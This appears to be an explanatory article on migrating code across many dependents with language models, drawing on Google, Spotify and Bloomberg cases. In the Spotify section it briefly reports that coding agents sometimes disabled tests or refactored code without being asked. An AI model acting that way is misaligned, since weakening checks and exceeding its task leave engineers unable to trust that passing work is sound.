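# Using language models to migrate code and upgrade dependencies across many dependents

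## What a migration across many dependents involves

A code migration moves existing code to a new data type, library, language version, framework or build system, and is meant to keep its behavior the same for users. Companies migrate code to get security fixes, make it faster, or replace a design that has reached its limits. The work is ongoing because most software depends on other software that keeps changing. Companies now use large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work, since they can edit code as well as prose.

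A dependent is any program, team or user that relies on a piece of code. At Google, a team that replaces one widely used function or data type may have to change hundreds of thousands of references to it.

Some companies keep a separate repository for each project. Google keeps most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many teams, so one change can update a component and its dependents together. An engineer proposes a change by opening a pull request, or a changelist at Google, which is reviewed before anyone merges it. The owning team, which is responsible for the code being changed, normally does the review and must accept and deploy the change.

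Even in a monorepo, engineers split a big migration into many small changes. *Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter in Google's 2020 book on software engineering, reports that Google stopped merging such migrations as single changes long ago. As more engineers work in a repository, the largest change that anyone can merge in one step gets smaller, because somebody always edits one of the files in the meantime and the number of affected tests becomes unmanageable. The old and new forms exist side by side until the last of the small changes is merged. Google usually has one central team make the edits for everybody, because that team already knows the new system and each of the others would have to learn it for a single use. Migrations that teams are left to do in their own time rarely finish, partly because engineers copy existing code and so keep spreading the old form.

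### Hyrum's law

Dependents often rely on things a program observably does that no specification or documentation promises. Hyrum Wright spent years on infrastructure migrations at Google and saw even simple library changes cause failures in distant systems. He observed that once an API (the set of functions and data formats through which other programs use a piece of code) has enough users, the promises in its contract no longer matter. In the words of Google's book, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody." Titus Winters named this observation Hyrum's law.

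The order of results is a typical case. The Go Blog's *Backward Compatibility, Go 1.21, and Go 2* describes a new sorting routine in version 1.6 of the programming language Go, about 10% faster than the old one. A program that sorted color names by length printed green, white, black under version 1.5 but white, green, black under 1.6. Both orders are correct because all three words have five letters, but any program or test that expected the old order breaks. The Go team checks every release against a stored list of the language's public functions and types, but this check cannot catch such a change because the functions and types stay the same.

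A change in order caused a much larger failure in January 2026. The internet company Cloudflare runs 1.1.1.1, a service that looks up the numeric address behind a name such as www.example.com. Its answers can contain aliases, which point from one name to another, as well as the final address. Cloudflare's engineers changed the code that assembles these answers to save memory, and the aliases sometimes came after the address instead of before it. *What came first* (Neuteboom, 2026) explains that a lookup function common on Linux reads the records once, from top to bottom. When the address came first, the function skipped it because it was not yet looking for that name. It then read the alias, reached the end of the records, and treated the answer as empty. Three models of Cisco network switch went into reboot loops.

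The governing standard, from 1987, describes an answer as "possibly preface" by aliases, which may or may not require aliases to come first. Cloudflare had always put them first but had no test for that order. The change reached the company's testing environment four weeks before the global release. The release had reached 90% of servers before engineers declared an incident and reverted it.

Upgrading somebody else's software can have the same effect. In January 2023 GitHub, which hosts source code for much of the software industry, installed a new version of Git, the program that packs the code into downloadable archives. According to GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023), the new version compressed the archives differently by default, which changed their bytes but not the files inside. Many systems record a checksum, a short value computed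 from an archive's bytes, and refuse any later download that does not match it, so their downloads failed. GitHub had long believed that it should not guarantee the exact bytes, but it had not always made this clear to users. It rolled back the upgrade and promised to keep the bytes stable for at least a year.

Programs also parse error messages written for people. In *Possible to change error messages returned by couchbase server?*, a user of the Couchbase database reports that upgrading from version 4.5.6 to 5.5.4 changed the message for a missing document. Many of the user's applications parsed the old message, so the user asked whether the server could go back to it until they were all fixed. Sometimes the text is the only way for a program to identify an error. sslavic (2019), in *net/http*, asked Go's developers for a distinct error type for oversized web requests, because the standard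 library returned only text, which programs had to compare word for word. The developers accepted the proposal in 2021.

Some languages try to prevent such reliance by deliberately shuffling the order of the items in a hash table, a common data structure with no guaranteed order. Google's book mentions code that uses the shuffled order as a crude random-number generator and would break if the shuffling stopped.

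None of these changes clearly violated a written promise. GitHub and Cloudflare restored the old behavior anyway, while the Go team kept its faster sort. What counts as "the same behavior" is therefore partly a decision that somebody has to make during a migration, and making it requires knowing what dependents rely on.

### A worked example: the bit that moves

A small example shows how a migration can lose behavior even when every visible step has gone well. It adapts a toy store that *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate a migration of numeric IDs.

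Each toy in the store has an ID, which the program holds as a 32-bit integer. The largest such number is 2,147,483,647, and the store is running out. The remedy looks simple: declare the ID as a 64-bit integer. But the store's programmers have also used the ID's top bit as a flag. If that bit is 1, the factory made the toy after 2024, and the website shows a "new" badge. The Java code reads the flag like this:

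```java
(toy.getToyId() >>> 31) == 1
```

The operator `>>>` is an unsigned right shift. It moves every bit to the right by the given number of places and fills the gap on the left with zeros. (The paper's own listing uses Java's signed shift, which would turn the ID below into −1.)

Computers store negative numbers with the top bit set, so a toy with the ID −5 is stored in 32 bits as 29 ones followed by 011. Shifting that by 31 places removes every bit except the top one, which leaves 1. The comparison is then true, and the badge appears.

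Once the ID has 64 bits, −5 is 61 ones followed by 011. The same shift by 31 places now leaves 33 ones, which is 2³³ − 1, or 8,589,934,591. The badge disappears because this value isn't 1. The top bit is now 63 places from the right, so the shift has to change from 31 to 63.

| Toy ID | 32-bit ID, shift by 31 | 64-bit ID, shift by 31 | 64-bit ID, shift by 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 8,589,934,591 | 1 |
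| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000,000,000 | does not fit | 1 | 0 |
| 1,230,000,000,000 | does not fit | 572 | 0 |

The third row shows a second error, in the opposite direction. The old shift gives 1 for every ID from 2,147,483,648 to 4,294,967,295, so all of these IDs would wrongly earn a badge. They are the first roughly two billion IDs past the old limit, which the store migrated to get.

The Java compiler catches some of the changes the migration requires. If another line copies the ID into a 32-bit variable, the compiler rejects it, because a 64-bit number may not fit. But it accepts the shift, because shifting a 64-bit number by 31 places and comparing the result with 1 are both legal operations. The type signature of `getToyId` doesn't help either, since it specifies only that the function returns an integer of a certain size. The programmers know what the top bit means, and a comment may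 explain it.

Tests help only if they use the right IDs. A test that expects a badge for the ID −5 fails after the change and exposes the error, but a test with the ID 120 passes before and after. Ziftci and colleagues recommend testing with numbers too large for 32 bits, such as 1,230,000,000,000. This helps find code that cuts off large numbers, but that example would miss the error here. The wrong shift gives 572, which is not 1, so the toy gets no badge. The test passes because an unflagged toy should have no badge.

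### Rule-based tools and where they stall

Before language models, companies with very large codebases relied on rule-based transformations, which are scripts that edit code by fixed patterns and give the same output for the same input. Most work on the syntax tree, which a compiler builds from program text and which has a separate node for every call, variable and number. A script that works on the tree can distinguish a call to `getToyId` from the same name in a comment.

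Google built several such tools. *Large-Scale Automated Refactoring Using ClangMR* (Wright, Jasper and colleagues, 2013) presents ClangMR, which edits C++. *Scalable, Example-Based Refactorings with Refaster* (Wasserman) describes Refaster, which lets an engineer specify a change to Java code by writing an example of the old form and one of the new in ordinary Java. To replace `s.length() == 0` with `s.isEmpty()`, for example, the engineer writes each expression once and declares `s` to be a string. Refaster then makes the replacement throughout the codebase, whatever name the variable has in each place.

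Wright reports that learning these tools usually takes less effort than editing by hand once a change needs more than 500 edits. Wright also reports that a few dozen engineers can use them to support tens of thousands of others, with thousands of changes going in every day. Most of those changes, though, had almost no effect on what the programs do. They were widespread textual updates for clarity, speed or future compatibility, the kind of change that rules handle best.

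Rule-based tools have trouble when the code to be changed is irregular. Nikolov and Taneja (2024), in *Accelerating code migrations with AI*, found that Google's existing tools worked well for uniform changes with few special cases, but ran into limits when an interface had to change together with its uses in several components and their tests. The toy store has the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule that turns every 31 into 63 would also change a 31 that stands for the number of days in January. A narrower rule that looks for `getToyId() >>> 31` would miss code that first copies the ID into a variable, passes it to another function, or uses a name for 31 defined in a different file. Someone has to write and maintain another pattern for each variation.

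There are many variations at Google's scale. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, mention IDs that the code turns into text far from where it uses them, and constants inside C++ macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before it reads the program. Following a type through all the code it touches is also difficult. Mesbah, Ketkar and colleagues (2019), in *Type Migration in Ultra-Large-Scale Codebases*, write that a type spreads through assignments and through families of related methods and types, and that the existing automated methods analyzed the whole program at once, which does not scale to the largest codebases. So people did the irregular part by hand, and widening a single ID that way took Google's engineers around two years.

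Migration is also harder in languages such as Python and JavaScript, which do not require type declarations, because a tool has less information to match against and fewer ways to reject a bad edit before the tests run. A uniform script is harder to apply when teams have their own build tools and formatting rules. Some systems, which Google's operations engineers call haunted graveyards, are so old or tangled that nobody dares to touch them. Wright's remedy is thorough testing, which has to be in place before the migration starts.

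A language model takes instructions in ordinary English and can adapt an edit to the surrounding code, so nobody has to foresee every variation. But its edits are less predictable than a rule's. An engineer can read a rule and know what it will do in every file, whereas a model may handle one file correctly and make a mistake in the next, so the steps after the edit matter more.

### The stages of a migration

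Nikolov and Taneja divide the work into three stages: targeting the locations, generating and validating the edits, and reviewing and rolling out the change. It is useful to separate editing from checking and review from release, which gives five:

1. Find the code that the change affects. In the toy store this means the line with the shift, but also any code that receives the ID under another name.
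2. Edit it. Some edits follow from the new type, such as a wider variable. Others, such as 31 to 63, depend on what the code is for.
3. Check the result. Engineers build the program and run its tests, and they may also run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results.
4. Review. A person, usually from the owning team, reads the change and accepts or rejects it.
5. Release the new version. Careful teams use a gradual release: they put the change in front of a small share of machines or users first and widen it if nothing breaks.

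Large migrations repeat these stages many times. Google's system for migrating IDs starts again every night with a new search until no unmigrated locations remain.

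## Finding the code that depends on what is changing

To widen an ID, an engineer first changes the line that declares its size. At Google this line is usually in a protocol buffer, which describes the fields of a record. A compiler uses that description to generate the functions that read and write each field. A field named `toy_id` gives Java programs the functions `getToyId` and `setToyId`, and gives C++ programs `set_toy_id`. Any program that calls these functions may depend on the ID having 32 bits, and the engineer has to find the places where it does.

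### Following references from one field

In the manual migration that took two years, Google's engineers searched the codebase for the generated names with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. Ziftci and colleagues report that these searches returned irrelevant matches and missed some uses of the IDs. A search for `toy_id` also matches an unrelated field called `toy_id_processed`, and it misses code that uses the ID under another name. Nikolov and Taneja write that the IDs are often plain integers, so a search for their type would also return every other integer. In *Code Search*, another chapter of Google's book, Neubeck and St. John advise programmers to use named types for this reason. If the ID had its own type, such as `ToyId`, an engineer could easily list all its uses.

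The automated system relies on Kythe, an index of the links between parts of the code. Kythe collects these links during the build, when the compiler works out which function or variable each name refers to. Kythe's *Schema Overview* describes the result as a graph in which every function, variable and type is a node, and every mention of one in a file links to its node. The call `toy.getToyId()` links to the function `getToyId` and to the function that contains the call. To find all callers of `getToyId`, a program follows the links backwards. Two functions with the same name have separate nodes, so the search does not mix up their callers.

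Neubeck and St. John report that building the index for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, takes about six hours on a group of machines. Google rebuilds its own index only once a day, whereas a new change usually appears in its text search within ten seconds. Code merged since the last rebuild is therefore missing from the index, but a later nightly search can find it.

The search starts from the field that an engineer wants to migrate, which Nikolov and colleagues call the seed. The system looks up every direct reference to the seed, then every reference to those references, and so on. Suppose that the toy store's badge check is in a function called `isNew`, and that `showToy`, which draws the page for a toy, calls `isNew`. By the counting that Ziftci and colleagues use, the search proceeds like this:

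| Distance | What the search reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | The call `toy.getToyId()` in the badge check |
| 2 | The function `isNew`, which contains that call |
| 3 | The line in `showToy` that calls `isNew`, and the class that contains `isNew` |
| 4 | The function `showToy` |
| 5 | Lines in other files that call `showToy` |

Nikolov and colleagues repeat the step three times. Ziftci and colleagues, in a fuller account of the same project, go to a distance of five. They found that beyond five, the list gets very long and few of the additional locations matter. But one function call can take two steps, as the table shows, so a search limited to five steps may reach only two calls away from the field.

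### Sorting the locations

Most of these locations need no edit. The lines that call `showToy`, for example, pass it a whole toy and do nothing with the ID. The system therefore sorts the locations into four categories, partly by matching text patterns:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-migrated | Certainly needs an edit | A test that sets the ID to −5 | The model edits it |
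| Irrelevant | Certainly needs no edit | The first line of a class | The system drops it |
| Relevant | Uses the ID, but no rule settles whether it needs an edit | The badge check with its shift | The model edits it if necessary |
| Left-over | Fits none of the other categories | An indirect reference that no rule covers | A developer examines it |

A test that uses the ID −5 counts as not-migrated because the new tests should use IDs too large for 32 bits. A test that already uses such an ID counts as irrelevant. In production code, Nikolov and colleagues look for casts such as `(int) seed.getLong()`, which convert a 64-bit number back to 32 bits.

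When developers examine a leftover location, they record their decision in the system's configuration, and the next run moves the location to the right category. The developers liked having an up-to-date list of what remained, but the sorting still took a lot of their time because many locations were ambiguous.

The two "certain" categories are only as reliable as their rules. One rule marks the first lines of functions as irrelevant, which is right for `isNew(Toy toy)`, but a function that starts with `restock(int toyId)` would need an edit on that line. If the rule dropped the line, the Java compiler would still reject any caller that passed a 64-bit ID, but a C++ compiler would by default accept the call and cut off the upper half of the number.

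### Why Google chose a superset

The search often finds a line near the code that needs editing rather than the code itself. In one of the toy store's tests, the program picks a random number, multiplies it by ten and passes the result to `setToyId`. The search finds the call to `setToyId`, but the lines that need editing are the two before it.

Data-flow analysis, which traces where each value comes from and where it goes, could find those lines. Ziftci and colleagues decided against it because it can take a lot of computing and, like rule-based edits, would need rules for every variation in the code. Instead, they search for every location that might need a change. The language model then receives each file in full, with the flagged line numbers as hints, and may edit any line. In one test, the search flagged three lines that used the same counter. The model changed only the line that declared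 the counter, which was enough.

A superset makes sense here because missing a location is much worse than including an unnecessary one. An unnecessary location takes some computing and perhaps a minute of a developer's time, while a missed one can truncate customers' IDs in production. To reduce the waste, Google's toolkit also shows the model a few examples and asks it to predict whether a file needs editing. Nikolov and Taneja report that these predictions were 91% accurate for Java files, but this figure combines both kinds of error. Reviewers can see and revert an unnecessary edit, but they have nothing to review when the model wrongly skips a file.

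### What the index leaves out

Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that even the superset may miss references beyond a distance of five, and they rely on the owning teams' tests to expose them. For two of the 39 IDs, which had required edits in 418 and 392 files, they also released the changes slowly and watched for problems.

A greater distance would not help when a program turns the ID into text. One program may write the ID into a web address or a file, and another may read it back as a number. The two programs share no function or variable, so the graph has no link to follow. The model sometimes makes up for this. In one example the ID also appeared inside a database query, which the test stored as a piece of text:

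```sql
SELECT * FROM Toys WHERE ToyId = 1
```

The model changed the number there along with the one in the code. It could do so because both were in the same file.

Constants in C++ macros are hard to find for a different reason. A macro that sets the highest permitted toy ID to 69,234,567 has no declared type, and its definition doesn't refer to the field `toy_id`. A search that follows references from the field may find a line that uses the macro but miss the line that defines it.

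An index of source code can also list too much, because some of that code never runs. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026), Corchero, Williams and colleagues compare the imports in Python source with the modules that production systems load.

If engineers leave the whole search to a language model, it may miss some of the required changes, and its output won't show which ones. *What a diff makes* (Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin, 2025) tested this kind of tool on a typhoid simulation that had to move to a new version of the library it is built on. The tool identified 65% of the required changes in one run and 80% with several runs. This was a single project, and newer models may do better.

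Google has kept the search separate from the language model in its newer systems too. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that move machine-learning models from the framework TensorFlow to its successor at Google, JAX. The agents plan the work and write the code, but Kythe finds the dependencies because it is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time. A language model then reads the main file and its direct dependencies, drafts a plan, and lists the other files it needs, chosen from dependencies that the compiler has confirmed. The system adds those files to the prompt and repeats the step.

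### Files that have to change together

Many Java programs used the Joda-Time library for dates and times before the language had a good one of its own. Google is replacing it with the standard package, `java.time`. Joda-Time's types have distinctive names, so finding their uses is easier than finding uses of plain integers. Deciding which files to change at the same time is harder.

If a function switches from returning a Joda-Time value to returning a `java.time` value, everything that calls it has to change too. Google had thousands of uses of Joda-Time, too many for one change, and could not count on every team having time for reviews. Nikolov and colleagues therefore start with directories whose reviewers are available. For each file in a directory, they use Kythe to build a graph of where the Joda-Time types are used and which files depend on one another. The graph shows which files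 belong together, how many others a change would affect, and whether any calls lead out of the directory.

They then group the files into clusters by size. In the simplest case, a class uses Joda-Time only internally, so its file can change alone. But an interface that many classes implement can bring hundreds of files into one cluster.

When a call crosses the directory's boundary, the engineers add a function that converts between the old and new types. Suppose the toy store's delivery code has a function that returns a Joda-Time `Duration`, and the billing code in another directory calls it. If only the delivery team has time to review, the delivery code moves to the new `Duration` and a conversion function turns the result back into the old type, so the billing code can be migrated later. Google already had a class with such functions, and the engineers include it in the prompt so that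 the model does not write its own.

The model receives a whole cluster at once if it fits into the prompt. With only one file at a time, it might convert a value unnecessarily because the prompt would not show whether other files still used the old type. *DepWareTrans* (2026), a study of migrations between programming languages that can run side by side, supports this approach. In its tests on open-source and industrial code, most failures came from inconsistencies between dependent files rather than errors within a file. Translating connected files as a batch made complete migrations possible where working file by file had failed.

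For small clusters at Google, technical leads estimated that the method saved about 89% of the time people would have needed. They based this on their experience with earlier manual changes, not on measured hours. For very large clusters, engineers still had to put the changes in order and coordinate them with reviewers.

The graph was also missing some references. Many Java programs use dependency injection, in which a class declares the kind of component it needs and a framework supplies one when the program runs. The delivery page may declare that it needs a `Clock`, while a separate configuration file sets the framework Guice to supply a `WarehouseClock`. The name `WarehouseClock` then never appears in the page's code. Play Framework's *Dependency Injection*, the manual of a web framework that supports Guice, explains that the program creates and checks these connections only at runtime.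 A graph built from calls in the source code can therefore put two files into separate clusters although they have to change together. Nikolov and colleagues were adding support for Guice, which they expected to cover most of the missing references. They also had trouble with `switch` statements that choose a branch by a value's type at runtime.

#### An interval without its end

Even if a search finds the right files, they may behave differently after the edit. Many Joda-Time types have a direct replacement, so the prompt can list the old and new names. But `java.time` has no direct replacement for `Interval`, which represents the time between two moments, so Google's engineers replace it with `Range`, a general-purpose type from the Java library Guava.

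According to Joda-Time's *Interval*, an interval includes its start but not its end. Guava's *Class Range&lt;C extends Comparable&gt;* lets the programmer choose between `Range.closedOpen(a, b)`, which excludes the end as Joda-Time does, and `Range.closed(a, b)`, which includes it. Suppose the toy store has one delivery slot from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 10:00 to 11:00. With Joda-Time, a delivery at exactly 10:00 belonged only to the second slot, but after a migration to `Range.closed` it belongs to both. Both versions compile, and both pass a test with a delivery at 9:30.

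The engineers therefore wrote in the prompt that `Interval` is not a drop-in replacement and that the model should use a closed-open range. They could write this rule because Joda-Time documents the behavior. The documentation also includes a less obvious rule. If a program passes `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, in place of an interval, Joda-Time treats it as an interval of zero length at the current time. This rule is not in the published prompt. Someone would have to find any program that relies on it, because that program would need extra code after the migration.

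### Matching test variables to experiment flags

Google constantly runs thousands of experiments on its products. In the simplest case, a flag set outside the program selects either the old or the new behavior. After the experiment ends, the flag often stays in the code with a value that never changes. Engineers then have to delete the flag, the branch that can no longer run, and any tests for that branch.

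The system that runs the experiments can list these stale flags. They are easy to find in production code because the function that reads a flag is named after the flag. For a flag called `show_new_badge`, the function might be `getShowNewBadge`, which a text search finds. Tests usually do not read the real flag. Instead, the programmer makes up a value and stores it in a variable with a roughly similar name, such as `badgeEnabled`, which the search misses.

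Cross-references could connect this variable to the function under test. But Nikolov and colleagues noticed that a person can easily match the two by looking at both files, so they gave the task to the model. They give it the files that use the flag and the tests for those files, which they can locate because Google organizes tests uniformly. They prompt the model to find a test variable whose name is similar to the flag's and which is also passed to functions that expect the real flag. The model marks each match with a comment, then uses these comments in a second step to delete the flag from the program and its tests.

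The difficult tests check several flags at once. If the model leaves in a test that no longer makes sense, the test fails, and the model or a reviewer can repair it. If the model instead matches the wrong variable and deletes a test that is still useful, the error is harder to catch because nothing fails, so the reviewer has to notice the missing test.

### Dependents outside the code graph

Kythe can follow a function call, but some programs depend on others only through data. A data pipeline reads one or more datasets and computes a new dataset from them for other programs to use. It may share no code with the programs that produced its input.

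In late 2025 Spotify wanted to replace two of its most heavily used datasets about users with new versions. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* reports that about 1,800 pipelines read these datasets directly and several thousand more depended on them indirectly. The team had six months to move the direct dependents.

Spotify's team found the dependent programs through Backstage, the company's developer portal, which records the programs that read each dataset. The team then used a code search to find the repositories that needed changes. This kind of record doesn't show which properties of the data each program relies on. For example, a pipeline may depend on a field never being empty. The record also can't show whether the thousands of pipelines further downstream will produce different results.

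The team made the edits with Honk, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code. At the time, Honk could not look up documentation or the structure of a dataset, so the prompt had to contain everything it needed. This was feasible for pipelines written with dbt and BigQuery Runner, two frameworks based on the database language SQL, because teams across the company used them similarly. The third framework, Scio, uses the programming language Scala and gives programmers more freedom, and its pipelines differed so much between teams that a prompt covering all the variations became unmanageable. The team gave up on migrating the Scio pipelines with the agent.

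Even the uniform pipelines needed more than a general guide. The team first had Claude adapt a migration guide written for engineers, but the guide didn't say which new fields replaced some of the old ones, so Honk guessed and was often wrong. Results improved once the team listed every old field and its replacement in a table. Where the right replacement depended on what a pipeline was for, the team told Honk to leave the field unchanged and add a comment linking to the guide.

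The team sent out 240 automated pull requests. One pull request can change several pipelines in the same repository, so the count doesn't show what share of the 1,800 pipelines the agent covered. Spotify estimates that the project saved 10 engineering weeks, but this is also its estimate for doing the whole migration by hand. The actual saving was probably smaller, since the team left out the Scio pipelines and the owning teams had to test the other changes.

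They had to do so because the dbt and BigQuery Runner repositories rarely had tests that ran during a build, so Honk could not check its work on most of the pipelines it migrated. Scio pipelines had such tests more often, but Honk was unable to migrate them. Spotify now wants to standardize its pipelines further and require tests in all of them. Its chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, argues more generally in Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026) that the standardization that helps teams of engineers also helps agents.

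## Producing the edits: what the model does and what fixed rules do

Once engineers know which files to change, they decide how much of the editing to give to a language model. The model can receive a whole file and rewrite any part of it, or it can answer one narrow question while an ordinary program writes the code. Google, Spotify and Bloomberg made different choices, which affect how predictable the edits are and how hard it is to correct a mistake that has spread to hundreds of repositories.

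### A whole file and a short prompt at Google

In Google's ID migration, the model receives a short prompt with each file and its flagged lines. Ziftci and colleagues print the prompt for the toy store. It instructs the model to make `toy_id` a `long`, Java's 64-bit integer, update the code that refers to it, and use IDs above ten billion in the tests. Negative IDs must stay negative, which keeps the top bit set in a test that expects a badge. The prompt doesn't mention the shift by 31 places, so the model has to work out from the surrounding code that the shift should now be 63.

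The model returns a diff, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to insert. The model can make small mistakes when it copies the old lines, so the system looks for their closest match in the file instead of requiring an exact one.

The system makes three attempts at each file and picks one at random from those that pass its checks. Ziftci and colleagues used the same model version throughout and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, but the same input could still produce different diffs. Developers liked that a second run sometimes worked where the first had failed, but disliked not knowing how many runs to try before editing the file by hand.

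A file that failed the checks in this project went to a developer. Google's shared migration toolkit can attempt a repair first. After a failed build or test, it sends the model the changed files, the error message and a request for a fix. Nikolov and colleagues report that this works in a significant number of cases. The toolkit can also try several prompts for the same files in parallel. Nikolov and colleagues found that flagging many lines sometimes gave worse results than flagging one and asking the model to apply the change throughout the file.

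The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code and engineering records. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google prepares such records. Google's code editor logs what engineers do, so a program can find when a build failed and when it next succeeded. The edits in between become an example of how to fix that error, and Google has collected millions of these examples without manual labeling. Code reviews supply another kind of example, made up of the original code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code. In a blind test with 29,000 Google developers, the customized model needed 23% fewer iterations than the standard one, and about 17% more of its code survived. The test covered everyday programming, so it doesn't show how much the training helps with migrations.

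### What Google's percentages count

Three developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs in twelve months, with 595 code changes in total. Ziftci and colleagues report that the model generated 74.45% of these changes, but this figure includes changes that a developer edited afterwards:

| Who wrote the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
| The model, then a developer | 229 | 38.48% |
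| A developer alone | 152 | 25.55% |

Developers therefore edited slightly more than half of the changes that the model had started.

The study also counts 93,574 "edits", of which the model made 69.46%. An edit is a single character inserted, deleted or replaced, and the count is the fewest edits that turn the old text into the new (the Levenshtein distance). Turning `int` into `long` takes three (replace the i, insert an o, and replace the t), though the paper gives four. This measure has little to do with difficulty. In the toy store, correcting the shift from 31 to 63 counts as two edits, while changing a test ID from `1` to `1000000000000L` counts as thirteen. The count also leaves out reading the code and anything a developer tried and then undid. The two largest IDs account for half of all the edits.

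Nikolov and colleagues report a higher figure for the ID migrations, where the model wrote 80% of the modifications in the merged changes. They also compared characters, but they don't describe the same set of 39 IDs. They say that in most cases a person had to revert at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary.

The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time for a migration compared with earlier manual migrations. Nobody timed the work, and the developers had helped shape the system through their feedback.

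The model sometimes only spread a statement over several lines, or added a comment such as `/* toyId */` in front of a number it should have changed. The system rejects a version that changes only spacing or leaves the syntax tree unchanged, so developers had to edit these files themselves. They also had to edit files too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The model made a smaller share of the edits for IDs that appear in a lot of Dart code, because its training data included too little Dart.

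### A prompt in place of a script at Spotify

Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* describes Fleet Management, the company's existing system for changing code in thousands of repositories. The system runs a script on each repository and opens a pull request with the result. It has produced about half of Spotify's pull requests since mid-2024.

The scripts worked well for regular changes, such as raising a library's version number, but even this has many special cases. Spotify's script for Maven, a build tool that lists a Java project's libraries in a file called `pom.xml`, grew to more than 20,000 lines. Few teams had the time and expertise to write anything more ambitious. In a talk covered by the software news site InfoQ (*QCon London 2026*, 2026), two Spotify engineers said that scripts could finish a migration in under a week for 70% of the company's software components, but edge cases held up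 the other 30%.

Spotify replaced the script with its agent Honk, a language model that runs in a loop and can edit files, start builds and run tests. An engineer now writes a prompt instead of a script. Fleet Management still selects the repositories, opens the pull requests, and tracks them until the owning teams merge them.

Spotify first tried existing open-source agents and then built its own. A user gave this agent a prompt and a search command that selected the files. Spotify found it awkward to choose the files because a broad pattern, such as every Java file, could fill the context window, while a narrow one could leave out a file the agent needed. The agent had ten turns per session and three retries, which was enough to change a setting or a single line. When it had to change a public function and every call to it, it often ran out of turns or lost track of the task. Spotify then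 moved to Claude Code, which keeps a to-do list and can hand parts of the work to other agents, and used it for about 50 migrations in the first months.

#### Writing a prompt for a thousand repositories

Spotify's engineers had little experience writing prompts at first. Some wrote vague requests that left out details the agent needed. Others tried to cover every case, but their prompts failed as soon as the agent came across something they hadn't foreseen.

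The homemade agent had done best with strict step-by-step instructions, but Claude Code did better when the prompt described the desired result without prescribing the steps, ideally with tests that would show when the agent had reached it. A few concrete code examples strongly affected the outcome. When a prompt combined several changes, the agent was more likely to fill its context window or finish only part of the work. After a session, engineers could ask the agent what the prompt had left out and use the answer to improve the prompt.

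A prompt sent to many repositories also has to specify when the agent should do nothing. One of Spotify's migrations converts classes built with the AutoValue library to records, a compact form for simple data classes in newer versions of Java. A repository on an older version can't use records, but an agent told to introduce them may try anyway. Spotify therefore advises engineers to state such preconditions in the prompt.

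The resulting prompts are long, and Spotify keeps them under version control so that engineers can test them and compare versions. It gives the agent only a tool that runs formatters and tests, a restricted form of Git, and a short list of shell commands. More tools would let the agent handle vaguer tasks but make its results harder to predict. When Spotify examined failures, it found that agents sometimes refactored code or disabled tests without being asked, even with these limits. The company admitted in the second part of its series that it was still "flying mostly by intuition" because it had no structured way to compare prompts or models.

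Spotify estimates that agents saved 60–90% of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but doesn't explain how it measured this. InfoQ reports that Honk reached 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days by March 2026, up from 1,000 every three months half a year earlier.

Scripts have still done far more of the work overall. At Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, Spotify's Niklas Gustavsson reported that Fleet Management had produced more than 2.5 million merged maintenance changes. Honk would need almost 70 years to produce that many at its March rate.

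### Extracting data at Bloomberg

Bloomberg, the financial data company, ran two migrations in 2026 that use a model in different ways. One covers about 6,700 repositories and moves C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a common public one. The other covers about 1,900 repositories and repackages Python programs so that each includes its own libraries instead of relying on a shared set.

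The old C++ build files have a regular format. Corchero and colleagues have the model read such a file and fill in a JSON object, which is a structured list of named values, with the source files, libraries, compiler flags and custom rules. A program checks this object against a schema that specifies which fields it must have and what each may contain. Templates then write the CMake file. For the toy store, the object might look like this:

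```json
{
  "name": "toy_view",
  "sources": ["toy_view.cpp", "badge.cpp"],
  "libraries": ["inventory"],
  "flags": ["-O2"]
}
```

A template would turn it into the following:

```cmake
add_library(toy_view toy_view.cpp badge.cpp)
target_link_libraries(toy_view PRIVATE inventory)
target_compile_options(toy_view PRIVATE -O2)
```

Since the model never writes CMake code, a faulty build file means that either the model extracted the wrong data or a template is wrong. For extraction errors, engineers tighten the schema or the prompt. They correct a faulty template once for all repositories. The schema can't catch every extraction error. If the model leaves out `badge.cpp`, for example, the object still contains a valid list of source files, and the mistake shows up only when the pipeline builds the project and runs its tests.

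Another 1,877 projects already followed a company-wide standard so closely that a fixed program could convert them without a model.

The Python repositories were too varied for templates. Some contain a single script with no build files, and others mix Python with C++. Bloomberg sorts them into 18 categories, and an agent writes the packaging files and rearranges the source code. Three categories, which together contain 337 repositories, each have a prompt template of 500 to 600 lines. The others share a general prompt that gives the owning team a starting point. The agent took an average of 63 turns and about seven minutes per run, compared with 13 turns and 48 seconds for the C++ migration.

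Even in the Python migration, most of the program code is deterministic. Corchero and colleagues count about 4,300 lines of it, against 230 lines that communicate with the model. Another 3,600 lines are prompt templates and reference documents. The deterministic code collects information about each repository, including records of how its programs run in production, and checks the result. It doesn't open a pull request when it finds something the agent can't migrate safely, such as a dependency that nobody can identify. Partly for this reason, the pipeline produced a pull request for only 80% of the repositories in the easiest of the three categories, and for about 55% in the other two.

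#### How the boundary moved

Bloomberg switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 during the project. The older model had been unreliable at working out what a Python program imports, so engineers had spent weeks on code to do this instead. The newer model could handle many of these cases, and the engineers relaxed that step. They also replaced brief instructions with longer reference documents. After that, the quality of the results depended more on how precise the documents were than on the model's ability.

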